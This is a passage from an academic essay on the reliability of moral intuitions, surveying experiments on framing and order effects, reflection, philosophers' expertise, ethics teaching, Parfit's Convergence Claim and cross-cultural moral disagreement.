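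The 7.5% figure is a minimum, and the true error rate may be far higher. The average would be 7.5% only if one group made no mistakes, as when 85% and 100% give the right answer. In our example both groups are divided, so the rate must be higher. If the act is permissible, 40% of the first group and 25% of the second are wrong, an average of 32.5%. If it is not permissible, 60% and 75% are wrong, an average of 67.5%. The 15-point gap between the groups guarantees only 7.5%, and the rest comes from disagreement within each group. We can't tell which of the two higher averages is correct without knowing whether the act is permissible.

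If the gap between wordings were zero, the minimum error rate it implies would also be zero, but that wouldn't show that anyone was right. If 90% of people call an act permissible under every wording, the error rate is 10% if the act is permissible and 90% if it isn't.

The gap also gives only the minimum share of people who would change their answer. If everyone who changed moved in the same direction, that share would be 15%. But if 40% moved from "wrong" to "permissible" under the second wording and 25% moved the opposite way, the totals would still be 60% and 75%, even though 65% of people would have changed their answer.

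This is a problem for Demaree-Cotton's method, because her 80% is the *highest* consistency that the group figures allow. McDonald and colleagues similarly object that a difference between groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgement depends on the frame. The obvious remedy is to give both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. However, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent.

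All these experiments change how a case is framed, so they don't show whether a person would judge the same case, in the same words, the same way some weeks later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that researchers have paid relatively little attention to this kind of stability.

### Reliable verdicts with unreliable strength

Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that Demaree-Cotton infers reliability from consistency. People can give the same wrong answer under every frame, so if framing leaves 80% of answers unchanged, that doesn't mean intuitions are right 80% of the time. Suppose that exactly 20% of people would change their answer. Each of them is wrong under one frame and right under the other, so together they add 10 percentage points to the average error rate. The other 80% may all be right or all be wrong, so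 the average error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

In his main argument, however, Andow grants that framing rarely changes which side people take. He thinks it would still cause trouble by changing how strongly they feel. In his example, John and Jane both have the intuitions that it is wrong to claim benefits one has no legal right to and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and only weakly about the second, while Jane is the reverse. A yes-or-no survey would record no difference between them, but they would probably design very different benefits systems.

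This matters most for hard cases such as Footbridge, where a frame that made one consideration slightly more vivid might change people's judgement. Framing may have less effect on what people count as relevant. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an experiment in which framing made no difference to people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally. If that result generalizes, Schechter's parents could trust their sense that both their own child and the local school matter, but would have less reason to trust their sense of which matters more.

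Andow's evidence comes from trolley experiments that used rating scales. In one, which had only 25 people in each group, the order of cases shifted the average rating of the standard Switch case from 2.68 to 4.08 on a six-point scale. That is a large effect, but it does not isolate a change in the strength of people's intuitions. An average can move because everyone becomes a little less sure or because some people change sides, as many did here. A better test would follow people who give the same verdict under both frames and check whether each person's ratings differ.

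His sharper point is that Wright's findings are compatible with strong intuitions being as easy to shift as weak ones. If a frame moves every rating by one point, someone close to the midpoint will cross it and change their answer, while someone near the end of the scale will move just as far and still say yes. Confidence would then predict stable answers, as Wright found. This hardly matters for the pond case, where the student only needs to know whether to wade in, but it matters for Singer's wider argument, in which the intuition about the pond has to be strong enough to outweigh the intuition that we may keep our money.

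Andow's remedy is to use the direction of intuitions and ignore their strength. He doubts that philosophers could fully manage this, because they often weigh intuitions without noticing. The remedy would also have a serious drawback, since it would rule out Huemer's 2005 policy of keeping whatever seems most obvious.

### Stable across people and situations

The philosopher Joshua Knobe expected experiments to show that intuitions are very unstable, meaning that people from different groups, or in different situations, respond differently to exactly the same question. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), he reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that he was wrong. He distinguishes instability from inconsistency, which means having intuitions that cannot all be true.

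Much of Knobe's evidence is about knowledge, free will and reference, but some of it is moral. In the Plank of Carneades, a shipwrecked sailor pushes another off a floating plank to survive. People disagree widely about how much blame he deserves, and the spread of opinion is almost the same among women and men. Toni Adleberg and colleagues studied this and thirteen other thought experiments in which philosophers had suspected a gender difference, and found a difference in only one, which was not a moral case. Knobe reports the same kind of stable division about free will. In a large international study, 47% of participants said that people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 53% said they could not, with no significant difference between regions.

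If the question has one right answer, roughly half of those participants must be mistaken, however stable the split. The Footbridge experiment is a moral counterpart. The order of the cases made almost no difference to people's verdicts, but they were close to evenly divided about whether pushing the man was acceptable. In Switch, most people agreed whichever case came first, but a noticeable minority gave verdicts that depended on the order. Stability and agreement are therefore separate, and a case can be hard even if nobody's answer to it changes.

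Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich responded to Knobe's earlier papers with a long list of studies that found differences between people. Many of these studies concern personality or style of thinking. For example, people with more empathic concern are more inclined to reject sacrificing one person to save several, and people who do better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers are more inclined to accept it. Knobe agrees that such correlations are real and limits his claim to differences between groups such as cultures, sexes and ages. In a reply published in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, he also insists that his case rests on the striking similarities many studies have found, not just on a failure to find differences. His concession still matters for ethics. If a person's verdict on a dilemma partly reflects how empathetic they are, it may be stable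 and still be as much evidence about them as about the dilemma.

The evidence on situations has moved firmly towards Knobe's view. Lenman's story about hypnosis and the word "often" resembles a real experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt. Their participants were hypnotised to feel disgust at a particular word, then read about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of them found something wrong with his behaviour, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". If disgust could distort intuitions about such an easy case, it could distort any intuition. But *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds severe publication bias in the research on disgust and cleanliness, along with several failed replications, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support a real effect. Knobe (2025),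 in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, draws the same conclusion about social psychology more widely, and says that sitting at a dirty desk doesn't transform anyone's moral judgements.

Framing effects have held up, and Knobe now thinks they show inconsistency rather than instability. In the disease problem, his intuitions are that he should take the certain option when it is described as saving 200 people, that he should take the gamble when the certain option is described as leaving 400 to die, and that the right answer must be the same in both versions. He has all three intuitions at once, and none goes away. He compares them to a visual illusion, which looks the same even after we know it is an illusion.

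This account fits the disease problem well but not the order effects. People who judge Switch after Footbridge are less likely to approve than people who judge it first, even though both groups read the same question. This is instability by Knobe's own definition, even if it affects fewer cases than he once expected.

His comparison with illusions shows how little stability proves on its own. Two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and one with arrowheads pointing outwards, consistently look unequal to most people. A survey would find wide and stable agreement on the wrong answer. We can expose that mistake with a ruler, but a person who recognises that the two versions of the disease problem describe the same choice learns only that one of their answers must be wrong, and still has to work out which.

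## Experiments on reflection, information and training

Someone who notices that their answers to the two versions of the disease problem are inconsistent can stop and think, find out more, or study some ethics. Experimenters can get people to do each of these things. Each brings them slightly closer to ideal conditions, though a student who waits 40 seconds before answering is still far from being Firth's ideal observer.

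Such a small step is enough to test some claims. If a philosopher says that a minute's careful thought protects people from framing effects, experimenters can give people a minute to think and check whether the framing still affects their answers. Predicting what people would think under ideal conditions is much harder. Suppose that 30% of a class think it is wrong to eat lamb, and that after a month of study 40% do. With more study, the figure might climb to 100%, settle at 45% or fall again. The class is also more divided than before, because it is closer to an even split. This doesn't show that the students would still disagree under ideal conditions, since a class that moves gradually from one consensus to the opposite one has to pass through an even split. If the figure doesn't change, a month may have been too short, or the students may already hold the views they would keep however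 long they studied.

A change in judgement is also not necessarily an improvement. Experimenters have no known correct answer to the lamb case, but they can look for faults that people on every side would recognise, such as giving different answers when the cases come in a different order, or finding a weak argument as persuasive as a strong one.

### Puzzles and pauses

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to make people more reflective by giving them puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

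Some participants did the puzzles before judging three dilemmas, and the others did them afterwards. In the first dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting a dying man, so that the oxygen lasts. In the second, a mother can save herself and her neighbours from soldiers only by smothering her crying baby, whom the soldiers would otherwise kill too. The third was the footbridge case. Participants rated each killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, reports average ratings of 3.77 for people who did the puzzles first and 3.25 for the rest. The analysis covered 92 people, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

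Later attempts have mostly failed to find this effect. When Attie and Knobe repeated the experiment with about 300 people, the averages were 3.19 and 2.99, a gap that chance could easily produce. A student replication by Fereday found a slightly lower average among people who did the puzzles first, although with 84 participants it could easily have missed an effect of the original size. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but the statistics Pereira reports imply a comparison of only 17 people.

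FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online register, lists two attempts at replication and classes both as failures. One belongs to the large replication project that Cova, Strickland and colleagues describe in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. The other is a "rescue", in which experimenters redesign a study after a failed replication so that the effect has a better chance of appearing. Pereira planned a rescue with less familiar puzzles, since many online participants already know the bat-and-ball puzzle.

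Even if the effect had been reliable, it would have been hard to call it an improvement. Greene thinks that reasoning favours consequentialist answers and that this is some reason to accept them. Someone who believes that the mother must not smother her baby would say that the puzzles had made people's judgement worse.

The second experiment by Paxton and colleagues used a better standard for judging whether reflection helps. Participants read a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, then either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to think. This looked like evidence that reflection improves moral judgement, because people who disagree about incest can still agree that a good argument should have more influence than a bad one.

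It has not replicated either. In a paper with the same main title, Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022) gave Czech students either two minutes to think about the argument or no time at all. Among the first 347 students, neither the time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. Among another 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, and two minutes' thought did not increase its advantage.

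Some evidence suggests that reflection moves people in the opposite direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research that separates three things that a single acceptability rating combines: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to norms and did not change the other two, though the third experiment found no effect. When experimenters ask for a quick answer and then a considered one, most people whose considered answer is consequentialist had also given that answer the first time.

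### Four ways to make people think

Defenders of intuitions often object that experiments record people's hasty reactions, whereas philosophers rely on careful ones. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested this objection in five experiments with just over 1,800 people. Participants judged cases about knowledge, belief and the reference of names, and were not asked for moral verdicts. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, while ordinary people are divided.

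Kneer and colleagues tried to induce reflection in four ways. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering and promised others double pay for the right answer. They told a third group to expect to explain their answers, and gave a fourth group a mathematical puzzle first. They also compared slow responders with fast ones, and people who enjoy analytic thinking with people who prefer to follow their feelings.

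Encouraging reflection made almost no difference to people's judgements. In the first experiment, people who expected extra pay or had to give reasons seemed slightly more inclined to agree with philosophers about Wanda. When Kneer and colleagues repeated those conditions with 264 people, the tendency reversed, and the promise of money made participants *more* likely to say that she knows the time. They count the effect of asking for reasons as a second reversal, but their own figures show that this difference could easily have been due to chance. The experiments were only large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably, so reflection may still have small ones.

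Kneer and colleagues suggest that people change their answer when reflection shows it is wrong by their own standards, as it does in the bat-and-ball problem. On their account, people who are confident and find no such mistake look for reasons to support the answer they already have. This would explain why reflection helps with arithmetic more than with philosophical cases, but the experiments recorded only people's answers and so did not test it directly.

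It would also complicate Schechter's account of hard cases. Suppose a parent feels at once that the private school is wrong for their child, then spends an evening working out why and ends up with the same verdict and some reasons for it. If they have come to see what made the choice wrong, their belief is better justified than before, though an experimenter who recorded only the verdict would find no change. But they might have found equally good reasons for the other school if their first feeling had been different. To tell whether the parent saw what made the choice wrong or only rationalised the feeling, an experimenter would have to find out whether they could have been talked out of the verdict.

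Kauppinen argues that real reflection requires a conversation in which someone varies the examples, draws out implications and clears up misunderstandings. Kneer and colleagues reply that philosophers rarely do this before judging a case. They usually judge several cases first and then look for what explains the pattern. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to protect philosophers' existing intuitions, but it has little force against someone who thinks an *ideal* judge could settle a hard case. Such a judge would have the long conversation, which a 40-second delay does little to approximate.

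However, a puzzling pattern can persist even when people get more help. In one case that Kneer and colleagues used, a film executive doesn't care whether a profitable policy will make his films better or worse. People are much more willing to say that he knew the policy would make them worse than that he knew it would make them better. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect* (2026) describes experiments on this kind of asymmetry in which people saw both versions together, were given reflective puzzles and, in the last experiment, had the effect explained to them. The paper uses these experiments to challenge the view that the asymmetry is simply a mistake.

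### Professional philosophers

Years of training might change people's intuitions even if a minute's thought has little effect. Many philosophers have assumed that they are less influenced than their students by the order and wording of cases, which is known as the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. They presented pairs of cases in varying order. Besides the trolley cases, one pair compared a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, and another compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with declining to give up one's own. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

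The order in which philosophers judged the cases also seemed to affect their principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. This would explain why pushing the man in Footbridge is worse than diverting the trolley in Switch. Philosophers who judged Switch first were more likely to rate the two cases differently, and 62% of them later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who judged Footbridge first.

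If that result were reliable, it would be a problem for reflective equilibrium. Ordinary people revise their principles to fit their verdicts. In another experiment, participants considered a scenario in which their own verdict contradicted a utilitarian principle they strongly endorsed. They became less attached to the principle, and the change lasted several hours. That is how the method should work when the verdict is sound. But if a philosopher's verdict depends on which case came first, revising a principle to match lets the order of the cases affect every later judgement based on that principle.

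However, the effect on the doctrine disappeared when the same researchers tested more philosophers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The effects on verdicts about particular cases remained.

The 2015 experiment tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. They were also told to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case", which almost revealed what the experiment was about. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, twice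 that of the others.

Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on average when they saw that case first, and 4.2 when they saw it after one in which a man is pushed into the trolley's path or dropped there through a trapdoor. Neither training nor reflection detectably reduced this shift.

The framing effects were even larger. Participants considered disasters like the one in the disease problem and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. 79% of the philosophers gambled when the description mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. If the gamble is the right choice under both descriptions, 21% of the philosophers who read about deaths chose wrongly, as did 68% of those who read about people saved. If the certain option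 is right, the figures are 79% and 32%. So unless both choices are acceptable, at least 44.5% of the philosophers chose wrongly, averaged across the two groups.

One defence of them is that the two descriptions mean different things. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Then it would make sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same pattern in the second problem each person saw. Instead, answers to that problem moved towards an even split.

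They then checked whether any group of philosophers showed smaller effects. Of the philosophers in the study, 77% knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller effects. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The ethicists' larger shift may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that specialising helps.

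This makes Wright's finding that students were more confident about the cases on which their answers were stable less reassuring for defenders of intuition. A philosopher may sincerely report a settled opinion about the trolley problem and still be as easy to sway as a colleague who has none. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say their results surprised them, and they doubt that someone like Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, would change her verdict if the cases came in a different order. I suspect they are right, though a philosopher who has published an answer also has a reason to stick to it whether or not it is true.

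People who had to reflect judged the pushing and the trapdoor more harshly than the others did, and only 39% of them rated their two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. In Paxton and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, participants found such killings more acceptable after the puzzles. Philosophers disagree about whether harming someone as a means really is worse, so it is unclear whether the harsher verdicts are closer to the truth. The one standard everyone shares is that the order of the cases should not matter, and the people who had to reflect did no better by that standard.

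As in most framing research, none of these cases was as easy as the pond.

### When practice improves intuition

Weinberg and colleagues had already questioned the expertise defence in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), drawing on research about other professions. Like Greene, they stress that practice needs good feedback to produce expertise, which weather forecasters get the next day. Expertise also tends to be narrow, so skill at constructing arguments may not make someone any better at judging cases. A philosophy student who says that Wanda knows the time learns that most philosophers disagree, which is feedback about knowledge only if those philosophers are right.

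A defender of expertise might answer that philosophers learn to notice which details matter, even if their first reactions don't become more accurate. That is plausible, and it would help them meet Schechter's condition for a justified belief about a hard case. But the experiments on order effects suggest that philosophers don't weigh those details consistently.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers' verdicts also depended on whether a scenario described them or somebody else as the person acting. The effect was about as large as in non-philosophers but went in the opposite direction, so training can change a bias without removing it. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post about this research, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople on five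 well-known biases. The ethicists were vulnerable to some of them but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. This is the best evidence so far for the expertise defence, but it supports only a modest version.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training people with feedback might work better than teaching them logic or urging them to reflect. But someone would have to decide which answers are correct, and for hard cases the choice of that person would be as controversial as the cases themselves.

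### Students who studied the ethics of meat

Experiments on order look for changes in judgement that should not happen, whereas a course in ethics should change some people's minds, since it gives them new facts and arguments. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, examined whether such courses change students' minds and whether students then act on what they say. The third author is Peter Singer, who devised the drowning child example.

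In one experiment, 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes were assigned to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a comparison, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

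The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the rest. Students might have answered a questionnaire to please their teachers, but they would have had less reason to change what they bought.

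In a follow-up to find out what had caused the effect, 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism and discussed it, and half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who did not. Meat purchases fell again, perhaps more among those who saw the film.

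The film gave the students a little of the vivid awareness that Firth's observer has in full. It had no detectable further effect on their stated views, perhaps because the article and discussion had already given them the important facts, or had already persuaded those who were open to persuasion. This does not show that vividness makes no difference to moral judgement, especially since the film may have affected what some of the students ate.

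There is a fairly good case that the change in opinion was an improvement. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat know little about how the animals live, and few of them would say that knowing less improves their judgement. But one article and one discussion are not an impartial survey of the arguments, and the students might have changed their minds back after reading a good reply. The question was also only about factory-farmed meat, so someone who accepts benign carnivorism could agree that such meat is unethical and still eat the lamb. The results therefore show opinions changing on the part of the meat question where information matters most, but they don't address how to weigh an animal's good life against its early death.

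The students' views also did not converge. If 29% of a group agree with a claim and two members are chosen at random, one will agree and the other won't 41% of the time. If 43% agree, this rises to 49%. The classes could have started a shift to a new consensus or a lasting split.

### A semester of moral philosophy

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed students for longer. They compared 137 volunteers from an introductory ethics course at Princeton with 62 students who were not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups gave their views on 14 controversies, including meat, abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of donating to charity. They also rated how confident they were and how much each view rested on intuition or deliberation.

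Students chose whether to take the course, so those who took it might have been more willing to change their minds. But Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups in their initial views or in traits such as open-mindedness. Views also did not change on seat-belt laws and vaccine mandates, two controversies the course ran out of time to cover. This suggests that students' views changed because they studied the questions, not because they were a term older.

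On the other 12 questions, students on the course changed their views by about a quarter of a point more than the other students did, on a seven-point scale and counting movement in either direction. They were also more likely to cross from one side of a question to the other. Their answers shifted a lot on meat and luxury spending but hardly at all on abortion.

The students whose views changed most were those who came to rely less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but not with a change of view. This fits Kneer and colleagues' suggestion that people use reflection to support what they already think. The results also suggest that arguments might change minds by giving people reasons to distrust their first reactions. The evidence is fairly weak, since it depends on students' reports of how they reached their opinions. Oktar and colleagues also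 asked half the students on the course to reflect each week on how intuition can bias judgement, which had almost no detectable effect.

Learning to distrust an intuition is an improvement only if the intuition is unreliable. By Huemer's standards, the feeling that we may buy luxuries while distant children die is a good candidate for distrust. Distrusting the feeling that we must rescue the child in the pond would be harder to justify. The questionnaire asked about controversies and left out easy cases like the pond, so we can't tell from the results whether students got better at judging which intuitions to distrust or just became more sceptical of intuitions in general.

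Courses in professional ethics offer a partial comparison, since many of their questions have accepted answers. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that researchers should not experiment on people without approval. Teachers can therefore say in advance what would count as progress, which they cannot do for abortion or the lamb. Oktar and colleagues cite an analysis of 150 studies of science ethics courses, which found an average improvement of 0.48 standard deviations on measures such as noticing ethical issues and endorsing appropriate judgements.

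The students broadly agreed about meat and luxury spending at the start of the semester but were divided by the end. Oktar and colleagues mention this as evidence that the students were not simply copying one another or their instructor, who kept his own opinions private. It is also a reason not to expect better-informed people to agree more. The original consensus may have been no more than a shared habit, in which case losing it was progress, and a defender of convergence could hope that the students would agree again after enough thought. To test this, researchers would have to follow the students for years and see whether those on opposite sides moved towards each other.

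## Surveys, fieldwork and history on lasting moral disagreement

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit thought that nearly everyone would agree about moral questions if conditions were good enough. No researcher has tested this by following ethics students for decades to see whether their opinions about eating meat converge. The best available evidence comes from professional philosophers who have spent whole careers on such questions, from communities that have disagreed for generations, and from Britain, where slavery once divided opinion and now has hardly any defenders.

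### Parfit's prediction

In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made the Convergence Claim. It says that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what is right and what people have reason to do if everyone knew the relevant facts, meant the same thing by words such as "ought", had thought hard about the arguments and was under no distorting influence. According to *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), a reader's outline of the chapter, he regarded this as an empirical claim, although deciding which conditions are ideal is partly a normative question.

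This mattered a great deal to him because he held a tracking view, on which we recognise moral truths by intuition and careful thought. If well-informed, careful people would go on disagreeing for ever, it would be hard to believe that any of them could recognise such truths.

Parfit was optimistic mainly because he thought ideal conditions would remove the causes of many existing disagreements. People have different factual and religious beliefs, have interests to protect, and dislike admitting mistakes. Some disputes are partly verbal. When Sidgwick wrote that a person ought to give up their life to save several strangers, he meant that they would have most reason to do so from an impartial point of view. Someone who disagrees may be thinking of the reasons people have from their own point of view. Other disputes are about how to apply a principle that both sides accept. If one society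 expects parents to bring up their own children and another raises children communally, both may be trying to do what is best for children.

People can also agree about which acts are wrong and disagree about why. Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. The theories are Kant's ethics, Scanlon's contractualism (which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (which recommends the rules that would make things go best). Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* quotes his image of philosophers climbing the same mountain on different sides. But he had to revise the theories first. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) explains that he dropped Kant's appeal to the policies people act on and wanted Scanlon to let the number of people affected count. A follower of Kant or Scanlon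 who rejects these revisions still disagrees with the rule consequentialist.

Parfit's best example of existing agreement is that suffering is bad for the person who suffers. Some philosophers, including the Stoics, have denied this, but he thought they were defending a theory or using "bad" in an unusual sense. The outline's author suspects this agreement shows little, because "suffering" may already mean an experience that is bad to have. Evers and Streumer had a similar doubt about moral claims that are supposed to be true by definition.

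Parfit allowed that people might still disagree about borderline cases, such as the status of human embryos, that some questions have no determinate answer, and that comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise. But Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, reports a difficulty with relying on such exceptions. If a question had no answer, we might expect competent people to notice and stop taking sides, yet they take sides fiercely on many of the questions that divide them most.

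The vaguest part of the claim is "distorting influence". If the term covered anything that leads people to the wrong moral conclusion, the claim would be trivial, so Parfit wanted a test that does not depend on the conclusion. Self-interest fairly easily counts as distorting by that test. The outline's author is less sure that attachment to one's existing beliefs does, though Parfit counted it too. A person who hears every argument against eating meat and still thinks it permissible may be stubborn, or may have correctly judged that the arguments fail.

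### What philosophers believe

Some theorists give special weight to disagreement among philosophers because, as Tersman explains, philosophers have the training, the time and the knowledge of one another's arguments that ordinary people lack. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about their views in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes the second survey, for which they invited 7,685 philosophers and received 1,785 completed replies.

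In the standard trolley case, 63% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that one ought to divert the trolley, and 13% towards the view that one ought to leave it alone. In the footbridge case, 56% were against pushing the man and 22% were for it. The rest gave other answers. Some of those answers may reflect the question's wording, since a philosopher who thinks that diverting the trolley is permissible but optional does not think that one *ought* to do either.

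The philosophers split almost evenly on meat, with 48% saying it was permissible to eat it in ordinary circumstances and 45% saying it was wrong, including 18% who also rejected other animal products. Someone who defends benign carnivorism but condemns factory farms could have answered either way, depending on what they took "ordinary circumstances" to mean. Philosophers largely agreed about abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, a question that divides the public, with 82% saying it was permissible and 13% saying it was not.

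Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the headline results of the two surveys directly. They counted people who skipped a question among the "other" answers in 2009 but left them out in 2020. The table removes that difference by giving each answer as a share of everyone who completed the survey, and it counts only people who chose a single theory.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley | 68% | 62% |
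| Don't switch | 8% | 13% |
| Deontology (some acts are wrong even if they have the best results) | 26% | 19% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics (what matters most is good character) | 18% | 24% |

The surveys also differed in other ways. The 2009 survey covered 99 leading departments in a few regions, whereas the later one included philosophers around the world who publish in English and made it easier to endorse several theories at once. Some of the apparent changes may therefore come from asking different people in a different way. Even so, there is no sign that any theory is winning. Virtue ethics rose from third place to first, but only about a quarter of respondents supported it.

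Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and Parfit thought it too early to give up hope of convergence. He pointed out that people have practised secular ethics for a relatively short time, and compared religion's earlier constraints on moral thought with its constraints on science before the scientific revolution. This is a fair reason for patience, but it also makes the Convergence Claim harder to test, since its defenders can always say that more time is needed.

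Agreement among philosophers is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect who enters and stays in the field rather than the effect of training. In the first survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all respondents. This doesn't show that studying the arguments leads people to believe in God, since believers are more likely to choose that specialism. Similarly, students who find trolley cases silly may give up ethics after one course, while those who find it natural to compare five deaths with one may stay and eventually answer surveys. Selection can also produce disagreement, because a young philosopher who agrees with everyone has little to publish, so the profession may favour people with unusual views.

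The survey has its own selection problem, as 77% of those invited did not complete it. To separate the effects of training from those of selection, researchers would have to question the same people before they began studying philosophy and repeatedly afterwards, including those who left the field. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order in which philosophers see two cases still influences their verdicts, so when two philosophers disagree, the judgement of at least one may be distorted.

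### Brandt among the Hopi

Philosophers also mostly share an education and a professional culture. Brandt, who later proposed the Qualified Attitude Method, looked for disagreement between people with less in common. In the 1940s he did fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people of northern Arizona, and published the results in 1954 as *Hopi Ethics*.

Brandt was most struck by how the Hopi treated animals. Doris and Stich (2012) recount in *As a Matter of Fact* that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Many white Americans would have objected, but one man told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected.

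Brandt knew that a difference in factual belief might explain this. If the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that animals were rewarded after death for what they had suffered, their tolerance would not be evidence about their basic values. He looked for such beliefs and found none. The Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did, which should have made them more protective. He concluded that the two groups probably differed in their basic attitude towards causing animals pain.

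This study is valuable because Brandt looked for factual differences that might explain the disagreement, which most reports of exotic customs do not do. But a researcher can rule out only the factual differences they think of. People who agree that a bird feels pain may still disagree about how much it feels, or may never have imagined the experience vividly, as Firth's ideal observer would. Some of Brandt's informants remarked on his "hard questions", which suggests that they were working out answers to unfamiliar questions on the spot.

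It is also unclear what the two groups disagreed about. Adults who don't stop a child's game may think that the game is fine, or may think that adults should let children learn for themselves. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has criticised Brandt's conclusion, and it is hard for any such study to show that people from two cultures are judging the same act. Either group may also have been biased. A white American who was appalled by how the birds were treated might have eaten chicken without wondering how it had died, and this habit is as likely to distort judgement as anything Brandt found among the Hopi.

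His evidence therefore refutes the idea that moral disagreements always come from *obvious* factual disagreements, but it does not show that the Hopi and their critics would still have disagreed after learning everything relevant about birds and discussing the matter at length.

### Insults in the American South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias wanted a case with better measurements, so in 2008 they used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Nisbett and Cohen attribute this to a Southern "culture of honour", which permits a harsh response even to a small insult. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders in places such as Scotland. Thieves can drive off a herd in one night, so a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect it.

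In one of their experiments, white male students at the University of Michigan walked down a narrow corridor, where a man working for the experimenters bumped into some of them and called them an obscene name. Doris and Stich report that cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% among southerners who were insulted and by 42% among southerners who were not. Among northerners, the figures were 33% and 39%, so the insult seems to have had little effect on them.

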